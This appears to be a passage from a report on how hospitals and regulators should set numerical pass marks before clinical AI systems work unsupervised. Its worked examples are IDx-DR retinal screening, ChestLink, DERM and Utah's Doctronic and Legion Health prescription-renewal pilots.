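During the trial, the system made 40 errors in every 1,000 requests. The reviewer corrected 20 of them and the other 20 reached patients. If she stops reviewing after promotion, all 40 will reach patients, but the hospital expects 20 because that is the number she recorded.

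Planted requests with known errors, called *seeded test cases*, can reveal the problem. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of the seeded errors, then

*estimated true errors = recorded errors / d*

If she catches 25 of 50, *d* is 0.5 and the estimate is 20/0.5 = 40. With only fifty seeded cases, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. The true number of errors could therefore be anywhere from about 31 to 56, even before allowing for chance in the 20 she recorded. Even 31 is above the pass mark, so the hospital should not promote the system.

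A second reviewer provides another estimate. Suppose two reviewers check all 1,000 decisions separately and each finds 20 errors, of which ten are the same. Each has found half of the other's errors, which suggests that each finds about half of all errors. The estimated total is again 40:

*estimated true errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both*

This works only if the reviewers miss errors independently. If neither opens scanned letters, both will miss the errors in them, and the estimate will be too low.

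### Safeguards that make the evidence usable

The best protection against deference is the sample rule's requirement that a clinician decide before seeing the AI's answer. Vedadi and colleagues hid the source of each draft, but the reviewers still read the draft first, so it could influence them regardless of who wrote it. Making a fresh decision takes longer than approving one, so a hospital could use independent reviewers for a random fifth of requests while the ordinary reviewers check everything. The hospital can then see how much deference weakens review by looking at the errors that the ordinary reviewers approve and the independent reviewers avoid. Unlike the company-employed reviewers in Utah's pilot, the independent reviewers should not work for the developer.

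The sample rule requires both decisions to be judged blind, which is difficult to arrange because AI often writes in a recognisable style. Brodeur and colleagues used software to put AMIE's and the doctors' plans into the same format, and shortened the longer list of diagnoses to match the other. They then asked the raters to guess which plans were AMIE's. The raters guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The blinding was helpful but incomplete, and other trials should run the same check.

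Two reviewers should also judge some of the same cases, to show how often competent clinicians disagree. In Penda's first study, two physicians separately rated 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the type of error, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For diagnosis, where they found errors in about a third of visits, this works out to about 66% agreement, compared with 56% expected by chance. When reviewers disagree this often, one reviewer's verdict is weak evidence about any single case, and a high pass mark for concordance would require the AI to agree with a doctor more often than doctors agree with each other.

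Seeded cases need to resemble the AI's real errors. If the hospital plants only obvious errors, such as a tenfold overdose, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and *d* will be too high. The set should include subtle omissions, such as a potassium result that the AI overlooked. Reviewers should know that the hospital uses seeded cases but not which cases are seeded, and a separate check must prevent any seeded prescription from reaching a pharmacy.

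Reviewers can't find every error by reading, so the hospital also needs to follow up patients long enough to see the relevant harm. Agweyu and colleagues lost contact with fewer than 1% of their patients, but their 14-day follow-up would be too short to catch the slow rise in potassium that lisinopril can cause. In the Boston study, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the medical records eight weeks after each appointment. A similar review of renewals could look for new blood tests, hospital admissions and drug changes. It should include patients whose requests the AI refused or escalated, since they may have gone without treatment.

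Finally, the hospital should register the protocol publicly before the first case. The protocol should fix the software version, the operating scope, the pass marks, the choice of reviewers and the definition of an error, including whether a supervisor's remark to a patient counts as one. Brodeur and colleagues registered their study and planned a pause in recruitment after the first ten patients, during which staff read all the transcripts. The hospital's protocol should also specify what happens if the developer changes the model partway through. The safest rule is to restart the count unless the developer can show that the new version makes the same decisions on the earlier cases.

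## Worked example: image-reading systems cleared against set targets

IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease, began operating autonomously in 2018 after a registered trial with pass marks fixed beforehand. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Clinics have used it for eight years, so we can compare the trial results with what happened afterwards.

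### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx-DR is software that lets a family doctor's office test for the disease. An assistant takes two photographs of each eye, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the clinic should refer a patient who tests positive to an eye specialist and screen one who tests negative again in 12 months.

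The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary-care practices in 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision, floaters or past retinal surgery. The assistants who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If the software rejected their photographs three times, they widened the patient's pupils with eyedrops and could try three more times.

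Professional photographers then took a second set of pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that measures its thickness. Three graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin judged the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers. This reference standard is much stricter than an ordinary eye examination. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found only 33%, 34% or 73% of the disease when judged on the same grading scale.

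Clinic staff didn't see IDx-DR's diagnoses during the trial, so it amounted to shadow mode. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and held the results until the end. IDx-DR then moved to autonomous operation without a stage in which clinicians reviewed its diagnoses before acting on them. Skipping that stage was reasonable because a family practice rarely has anyone qualified to check a retinal photograph.

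### What the targets required

The trial set a target of 85% for *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that the system detects, and 82.5% for *specificity*, the share of patients without it that the system clears. IDx-DR scored 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity.

The statistical test was easier to pass than these targets suggest, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. The lower limit for specificity was 88.3%, well above its target. A promotion rule should therefore specify whether the estimate or the lower confidence limit has to reach the target. Abràmoff and colleagues also write that the targets reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. Expected enrolment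 is a poor reason for setting a target, and the EMA makes much the same objection to choosing a margin so that a feasible trial can meet it.

In raw numbers, the software missed 25 patients. What that means depends on the denominator.

| Patients counted | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 198 with more than mild retinopathy | 12.6% |
| 581 who received a negative result | 4.3% |
| 819 with usable results | 3.1% |

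A pass mark should use the share of diseased patients missed, as this trial did, rather than the share of negative results that are wrong. The second figure matters most to a patient who has just received a negative result, but it falls when the disease is rarer, even if the software is no better. It was 4.3% in the trial, where about 24% of patients had the disease. In a clinic where 10% have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would bring it down to about 1.5%.

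At least 24 of the 25 patients the software missed had the lowest grade of retinopathy that counted as disease, and it caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form. It was less reliable at detecting swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight, and missed three of the 19 patients whose scans showed it.

### The FDA's decision

The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, three months after the application. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the device to adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. A patient with a positive result must go to a specialist. If the software gives no result, the clinic must repeat the test or refer the patient.

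The agency accepted the risk of missed disease partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch what an earlier one missed. But in a separate study, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and for 23 of them every usable set of photographs produced the same answer. If the software misses a patient today, it would probably miss her again tomorrow. Another screening therefore helps only if the disease has become easier to see in the meantime. That is likely here, because the software caught everyone above the lowest grade.

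IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore. Digital Diagnostics' product page, *LumineticsCore*, still specifies the same camera and adults aged 22 or older with no earlier diagnosis, so eight years of use have not widened these limits. The device did open a route for competitors, and FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* lists products from AEYE Health and Eyenuk in the class that IDx-DR created. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that AEYE Health's system has since gone through three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients.

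Use is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* states that fewer than 5% of American patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023, although the manufacturer reports use in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

### Spectrum bias

A test can perform better in a trial than in practice because the trial's patients were easier to classify. This is called *spectrum bias*. A study that compared people with advanced retinopathy to people with healthy eyes would make almost any software look good, because it would leave out the borderline cases.

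An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a less selected group of patients, photographs taken by novices and a reference standard that could detect disease outside the software's view. A hospital that moved the system to autonomous operation based on the laboratory figure would have expected it to miss three in every 100 patients with the disease, but in the trial it missed almost 13 in every 100.

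The trial may have had a spectrum problem of its own. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find more people with retinopathy. About half of the 198 diseased patients came from this group. If their disease was more advanced than usual, the trial's sensitivity is higher than an ordinary clinic would see. The researchers adjusted the specificity for this recruitment but not the sensitivity. They argue that they had planned to recruit more severe cases, and that a trial with too few of them couldn't have tested whether the system misses the cases that are most important to catch.

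Measured sensitivity can depend as much on the reference standard as on the patients. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study of IDx-DR in people with type 2 diabetes. The system's sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. Even at 68% sensitivity, 97% of negative results were correct, because few patients had the disease. For the most serious disease, sensitivity was only 62% to 64%, far below the American result. A pass mark of 85% means little unless the rule also specifies the criteria that define a case.

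### Photographs the software can't read

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the software on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The software gave a result for only 63.4% of them. It couldn't analyse the photographs of 26.1%, and staff couldn't take a full set of photographs for the other 10.5%.

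Among patients with a result, the software detected 94.4% of severe retinopathy. It rated the disease as worse than the ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of patients and as milder in 4.8%. Overrating severity is safer than underrating it in a screening test, but it could fill specialist clinics with patients who don't need specialist care.

The patients without a result were older on average, and many had cataracts or small pupils. Among 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no full set of photographs, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. Leaving such patients out of the accuracy figures excludes some of the sickest. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, make this criticism of the field in general. They cite a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that counted only readable images and found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%.

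The German study by Hunfeld and colleagues does not show that IDx-DR fails on a third of patients in American clinics, because it allowed neither eyedrops nor retakes after the software had rejected a photograph. In the American trial, 64.7% of patients had usable photographs at the first attempt, almost the same share as in the German study, and retakes and eyedrops raised this to 96.1%. The German study also used the software well outside its American scope by including children, patients with known retinopathy and a second model of camera.

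Practice also helped. A medical student who took some of the photographs had 46.9% rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, then 18.8% after a break of 196 days. A hospital that tests an AI system only with experienced operators therefore doesn't learn how well it works with new staff.

A clinic's handling of unreadable photographs can determine whether the system meets its detection target. In the American trial, 33 patients had a reference grading but no result from the software, and ten of them had the disease. If the clinic sent all 33 home, the service would detect 173 of 208 diseased patients, or 83.2%, which is below the target. If it referred all 33, it would detect 183, or 88.0%. The device's safety therefore depends partly on the FDA's instruction to retest or refer such patients.

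However, if the German hospital had referred every patient without a result and everyone whom the software rated as having moderate or severe disease, it would have sent 54% of its patients to an ophthalmologist. A pass mark should be based on all eligible patients and limit the number of unreadable cases. Otherwise, a developer can improve the system's accuracy by letting it reject more photographs.

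### Other eye diseases and missed appointments

An ophthalmologist who looks for retinopathy may also notice glaucoma, but IDx-DR was built to detect only retinopathy. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 patients with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six would have glaucoma, and note that the trial wasn't designed to measure such findings.

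The FDA dealt with this through warnings that the device doesn't screen for glaucoma and that patients should still see an eye specialist. I doubt that every patient told to come back in 12 months will hear the second warning.

A negative result could lead some patients to skip an eye examination they would otherwise have had. This risk is greatest for people who already see an ophthalmologist, and a clinic could keep them on their existing appointments. But fewer than half of patients have the recommended examinations, so for many the alternative to IDx-DR is no eye test.

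Detection also helps patients only if they reach a specialist. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports two randomised trials of follow-up. In the American ACCESS trial, all the young people offered autonomous AI at a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a conventional referral. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye-care provider. In the Rwandan trial, 51.5% of referred patients attended their referral when they received an immediate AI-supported result, compared with 39.6% when they received a delayed result from a human grader.

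AI screening therefore seems to improve follow-up, but many patients still do not see a specialist. If the software detects 87 of 100 patients with retinopathy and 64% of those attend follow-up, about 56 see a specialist. Perfect detection would raise that number to 64, while raising attendance to 90% with the same software would raise it to about 78. Past a certain point, a clinic can protect more patients by phoning them than by requiring more sensitive software.

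### ChestLink and normal X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a narrower form of autonomy. It reports chest X-rays without a radiologist only when it can class them as normal with high confidence, and all others go to a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports that ChestLink received European Class IIb certification and that, according to Oxipit, it processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors.

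The company also announced a study of 10,000 primary care X-rays from Oulu, Finland. Oxipit (2022) states that the software identified normal studies with a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, and missed no critical findings. These figures make sense only if the software flagged 99.8% of abnormal X-rays and cleared 36.4% of normal ones, because taken literally they would mean that it cleared almost two-thirds of the abnormal X-rays.

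Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal. At those rates, ChestLink would release about 2,550 reports without a radiologist, and six of them would be wrong, about 0.2% of both the abnormal X-rays and the released reports. The claim about critical findings is harder to assess without knowing how many there were. If 100 X-rays showed one, catching all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 3%.

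ChestLink gives up a lot of efficiency for this caution, since it leaves almost two-thirds of normal X-rays to radiologists. IDx-DR has a much lower sensitivity, which is defensible because a wrong result from it often replaces no examination, whereas a wrong report from ChestLink replaces a radiologist's reading. Jia and colleagues criticise the high-confidence-normal design because it makes no use of the AI on abnormal images, where it might find something that a radiologist overlooks.

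According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit first ran a clinic's own X-rays through its software to see what share the software could clear with high certainty. After installation, the company evaluated the system again before letting it work autonomously. Local testing like this is a good precaution against spectrum bias, but the company that sells the product shouldn't judge whether it has passed.

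Hospitals don't have to use a system autonomously just because it is certified for that. According to Oxipit, the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken planned a pilot in which ChestLink would write preliminary reports on normal X-rays for radiologists. This is closer to review before action. Sectra, a medical-imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit, ChestLink's maker, in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

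### DERM and the decision to discharge

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions that might be cancer. Where a hospital permits autonomous use, DERM can discharge some patients with harmless-looking lesions before a dermatologist sees them. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on new technologies, conditionally recommended using DERM while hospitals collect more evidence.

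Discharge is riskier than a negative retinal screening because the patient with diabetes should be back in a year, while a discharged patient may return only if she notices the lesion change. Missed cancers are also harder to count than missed retinopathy. Every patient in the IDx-DR trial was supposed to have the reference test, but few doctors would cut out a harmless-looking mole just to check the software. Evaluators need to follow discharged patients long enough to see whether a cancer appears, perhaps through a cancer registry.

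The choice of denominator can be especially misleading here. Suppose 60 of 1,000 referred lesions are cancers, and a system discharges 400 patients, three of them with cancer. Its discharges were 99.25% correct, but discharging 400 patients at random would be right 94% of the time. The pass mark should be set on the share of cancers missed, here three out of 60, or 5%, with a separate and stricter limit for melanoma.

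### Why numerical pass marks suit these tasks

IDx-DR is designed to answer one question from a fixed set of eye photographs. Independent graders can answer the same question about the same eye, so an evaluator can count the system's errors. A positive result sends the patient to a specialist, who will correct a false alarm. These features make it possible to base the whole safety case on a few numbers.

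In all three systems, the decisions that no clinician checks are mainly those to leave a patient alone. A false alarm takes up a specialist's time and may worry the patient, but somebody reviews it before treatment. People drafting a promotion rule can therefore concentrate on missed disease and treat false alarms mainly as a workload problem.

Image analysis suits delegation partly because developers define the task so narrowly, as the incidental eye diseases illustrate. An image-reading system looks simple to evaluate because someone else remains responsible for everything outside that task.

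### Conversation and treatment

An AI that interviews patients has no fixed set of inputs, because its questions determine what it learns. If it never asks a man with stomach pain whether his stools are black, it may miss a bleeding ulcer, and a reviewer won't find the answer in the transcript. A fair test would need a second, independent interview, much as the IDx-DR trial needed a second set of photographs.

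The right answer may also go unconfirmed, as it did for about half of the patients in AMIE's Boston study. Evaluators can still set a pass mark for part of the conversation, such as a minimum share of patients with chest pain whom the AI must send to emergency care. Meeting that mark would justify autonomy for that decision, but not for the rest of the consultation.

Treatment adds a difficulty because the system's unchecked decisions can injure a patient who would otherwise have been well. Two doctors may reasonably choose different drugs, and a good choice can still turn out badly. A single accuracy figure would not capture these differences, so a pass mark for treatment has to be based on how severe any harm is and on what happens to patients later.

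Renewing a prescription lies somewhere in between. An unchanged lisinopril renewal resembles a negative screening result because the AI has found no reason to involve a doctor. A hospital could set a pass mark for the share of necessary escalations that the AI catches, as the sample rule does. But with a renewal, the patient gets more of the drug, and the record may not contain the fact that makes the drug dangerous. The closest equivalent to the Wisconsin graders would be a new potassium test for every patient in the trial, whether or not the AI or the doctor had asked for one.

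## Worked example: Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, its agreement with the developer set how many patients doctors would check at each stage, but not how well the system had to perform. IDx-DR's developers, by contrast, set numerical performance targets before the trial results came in.

The system belongs to Doctronic, an American company whose chatbot answers health questions and offers video visits with a doctor. Utah is testing it in a *regulatory sandbox*, a time-limited programme in which a regulator waives specified rules so a company can test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed the agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. For 12 months, the AI may renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, in supplies of 30, 60 or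 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

### From request to pharmacy

A patient opens an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches the patient's. It then searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the request goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

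Next, the AI interviews the patient. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it still works, and whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or escalates the request to a physician. An approved prescription goes to her pharmacy labeled as the work of an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.

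For the woman on lisinopril, the important question is the one about blood tests. She may truthfully answer that she had one last week, without knowing that her potassium was high. The workflow in the agreement has no step for retrieving laboratory results, so the AI could follow every instruction and still renew the drug.

State officials have considered this kind of gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) weighs whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record, comparing the benefits of access with the information clinicians normally have when renewing a prescription. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, lists improved health record requirements among the changes to the pilot. This change would help the woman on lisinopril only if the AI receives her recent test results as well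 as her diagnoses and visit notes.

### Three phases without pass marks

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. In each phase, Doctronic must report on a set of benchmarks.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; concordance with physicians; technical success |
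| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after it takes effect | The same, plus escalations requested by patients and by pharmacists |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

The agreement sets no numerical threshold for any of these benchmarks, so it doesn't specify whether 70% concordance would be good enough for phase two, or 99%. As signed, the promotion rule is met once 250 patients have gone through the system, regardless of the results. The state could still require further safeguards or end the pilot at any time for any reason, but it had not committed to stopping at any particular result.

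The benchmarks also omit the most important hazard, which is the AI failing to escalate a request when it should. None of them measures how often this happens or how seriously it could hurt the patient. The approval rate is hard to interpret, since a system that approved every request would score 100%. Doctronic must also report concordance separately for the renewals the AI accepts and those it denies, which is more useful because it would help the state distinguish a system that escalates too much from one that escalates too little.

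Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns about. But a patient whose potassium rises slowly after a renewal may never connect the rise with the AI or tell Doctronic. A systematic review of clinical outcomes comes only in phase three, once a year, and the whole agreement lasts 12 months.

### Evidence or schedule

The state has since described a stricter rule. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), an April letter to the medical board, promises that phase two will not begin until Doctronic demonstrates "consistent safety" in phase one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that pilots leave full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". It adds that an AI tool ordinarily has to meet a numerical threshold for agreement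 with clinicians, and that a tool that misses a benchmark does not advance.

These statements describe a safety criterion, but the state has not said what number would count as consistent safety for Doctronic, so officials could still choose one after seeing the results.

The state has also amended the agreement. According to the FAQ, the pilot used to advance after 250 filled prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and each move to phase two needs the policy office's approval. The amendment also removed butalbital (a sedative used in headache tablets) and flecainide (the heart-rhythm drug that had shared a class with lisinopril and fish oil).

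Counting prescriptions by drug group is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 easy renewals of vitamins and allergy tablets could have moved the system to phase two for blood thinners too. The original drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups reach phase two.

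The new count still measures volume rather than performance. It leaves out the requests that physicians refuse, because a phase-one prescription is filled only if a physician approves it. A system that needed 500 attempts to produce 250 approved prescriptions would qualify, as would one that needed 260. Even 250 cases without harm would rule out only harm rates above about 1.2%.

The signed agreement counted prescriptions instead of patients, which also weakens the evidence. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so the 250 prescriptions in a group could come from far fewer than 250 patients.

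### Conflicting accounts of the phases

The amendment explains why two published accounts differ. HLTH (2026) reported in January that a clinician would review the first 250 refills, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives 250 renewals for each drug class. The signed agreement has a single total of 250 patients, and the amended rule has a separate count for each group.

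Accounts of phase two also conflict, but the evidence better supports full review. HLTH and Fierce Healthcare both describe review of a 10% sample. However, the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the state's April letter describes clinician review soon after each prescription, with random sampling only in phase three. The FAQ's list of contract changes doesn't include any reduction in this review.

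If the AI makes five serious errors in phase two, a full review gives physicians a chance to find all five, but a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of including none of them.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began, and the FAQ, which also covers pilots approved in October 2026, announces no move to phase two. The original 12 months ended in late October. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, although the FAQ mentions up to two. According to the FAQ, the policy office must decide whether the pilot continues, and it remains unclear what the office decided. Its annual report to the legislature, due by the end of November, is the natural place to look for that decision and newer results.

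### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators, so the last column below applies them to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Result | Published figure | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed with renewal | 91% of recommended renewals | 655 |
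| First or second physician agreed with renewal | 97% of recommended renewals | 698 |
| AI escalated the request | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician agreed with escalation | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician found escalation overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

The first physician agreed with the AI in about 848 of these 1,000 cases, an overall concordance of about 85%. Most disagreements were about escalations the physician considered unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the policy office as saying it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

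The more worrying disagreements concern 65 renewals that the AI recommended but for which the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The woman on lisinopril could come to harm in a case like these. If the AI should have escalated all 65, it missed 65 of 258 necessary escalations, or about 25%. If it should have escalated only the 22 for which the second physician also withheld approval, it missed about 10%. Neither figure is an error rate, because a doctor may ask for a test that turns out normal, but both are much less reassuring than 91% or 97%.

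The 97% figure also overstates how much the physicians agreed with the AI. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had objected, and sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. Nobody reported a similar review of the renewals the first physician had approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Both physicians would have approved at most 91% of the renewals.

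Both reviewers also judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never learned about the high potassium result, both could honestly approve the lisinopril. Evaluators would have to check the patient's laboratory record to find the error.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there were 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval for a result of 91% would be roughly 84% to 96%. The agreement requires Doctronic to report the number of accepted and denied requests, so the state should be able to publish the counts.

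### Who checked the results

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. They questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, so they weren't simply approving everything, but they worked for the company whose product they were judging and reviewed decisions the AI had already made.

The state has two further sources of reassurance, the first of which is a set of risk ratings. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic used a published scale to rate cases in which its system and the clinicians disagreed. The reported cases were rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Unlike concordance, the ratings take severity into account, but they cover only disagreements, so they exclude any error that the clinicians also missed.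 If the raters didn't obtain a missing laboratory result, they also had to guess how dangerous the renewal was.

By that point, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Because a physician had to authorise every prescription, the lack of reports is evidence about the supervised service and very little evidence about the AI alone. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It had heard about the convenience of round-the-clock service and support for several languages, but planned to measure most benefits in later phases. Outside testing found potential weaknesses under adversarial use.

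The other reassuring result, according to the state's slides, is that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reason not to count every disagreement against the AI. But similar agreement rates don't show that the AI and the doctors make equally serious mistakes. For example, two doctors may disagree about whether a blood test is recent enough, while the AI may occasionally overlook that a patient is now pregnant.

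The slides also report that an independent evaluation has begun and that a third party will validate the reported data. Checking Doctronic's arithmetic would be useful, but it would not resolve the main uncertainty, which is how many errors both the AI and the reviewers missed. To find those errors, the evaluators would need to check a random sample of approved renewals against the patients' full records.

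### The medical board's objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The state had signed the agreement more than two months before the public announcement without consulting the board, even though the agreement provided for sharing performance results with it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that several medical professionals had reviewed the system before launch and suggested many changes. That answers the charge that no clinicians were involved, but not the board's complaint about when it learned of the agreement.

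The board also objected to treating renewals as routine. It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic, however, argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

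Both may be right, since the board describes what doctors should do and Doctronic describes what they often do. The better baseline depends on what Utah doctors actually do. An AI that asks about side effects may be an improvement if most of them renew lisinopril after a glance at the chart, but it may be worse if they usually check the latest potassium result. The pilot could have measured this by having physicians decide some requests before seeing the AI's answer, but in phase one they only review what the AI has done. The state therefore has no error rate for usual care to compare with the AI's.

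The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician still reviewed every renewal. The board had also accused the state of letting AI or other financial motives override patient safety, and the state denied having any interest in the financial outcome. The refusal was reasonable for phase one if the physicians examined each case properly, but it doesn't address the board's main worry about what happens when physicians no longer approve each prescription in advance. The policy office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

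### Objections from outside the state government

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the suspension in a May letter. It warned that pressure to work quickly could turn physician supervision into "rubber-stamp approval", and asked for records of when clinicians override the AI. The published results provide some of this information, and a 9% rate of objections suggests the review was more than a formality. Seeded test cases would show how much the reviewers miss.

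The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued in June that concordance alone doesn't show that the system is safe to work without supervision. It opposes letting the AI renew prescriptions autonomously until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors, wrongly approved or refused renewals, and effects on underserved groups. These measures are better than the ones in Doctronic's agreement, but the College doesn't propose a pass mark either, so it is unclear what results would persuade it.

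Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised several of these problems earlier, as summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She considered physician review and automatic escalation meaningful safeguards, but noted that there was little evidence from before the launch and no plan at the time for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. She also questioned who would be accountable for errors, since Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability.

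The evidence that Doctronic had submitted supports her point. The company's study compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or telephone visits and reported that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Two of Doctronic's founders co-wrote it. Even if its results are accurate, the study concerns new complaints and doesn't test whether the AI notices that a drug has become unsafe for a patient who feels well.

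Mello is also concerned about missed visits, because doctors use an expiring prescription as an occasion to see the patient and offer preventive care. Doctronic's agreement helps by limiting the number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician, but it doesn't specify the limit for each drug. Renewal without a visit is probably better than running out of tablets for a patient who can't get an appointment, but a patient who could easily have seen her doctor misses a chance for preventive care.

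Doctronic replies that it has been cautious. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the first list of drugs was "very conservative" and left out all injectables. He said the company hopes to add more drugs after proving the system safe, which is the right order. His co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some escalations overly cautious.

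Tuning the AI could reduce unnecessary escalations, which affected 87 in every 1,000 patients, but it might also make the AI miss more necessary ones. The results from the first five months would then apply to an earlier version of the system, so the state should normally restart the count of supervised cases. Mello, whom TechTarget quotes on the risk of "scope creep", similarly worries that vendors may change a tool after it has been accepted without facing the same scrutiny again.

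### Legion Health's numerical marks

Utah's later agreements come closer to safety criteria. *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (TechRepublic, April 2026) reported a deal with Legion Health, whose AI renews drugs such as common antidepressants. According to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI can't renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

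For the first 250 requests, physicians must review each case before the prescription goes out and agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, which allows Legion at most four disagreements. For the next 1,000, physicians review the decisions afterwards and must agree more than 99% of the time, which allows at most nine. The pilot moves to monthly random sampling only after meeting both thresholds.

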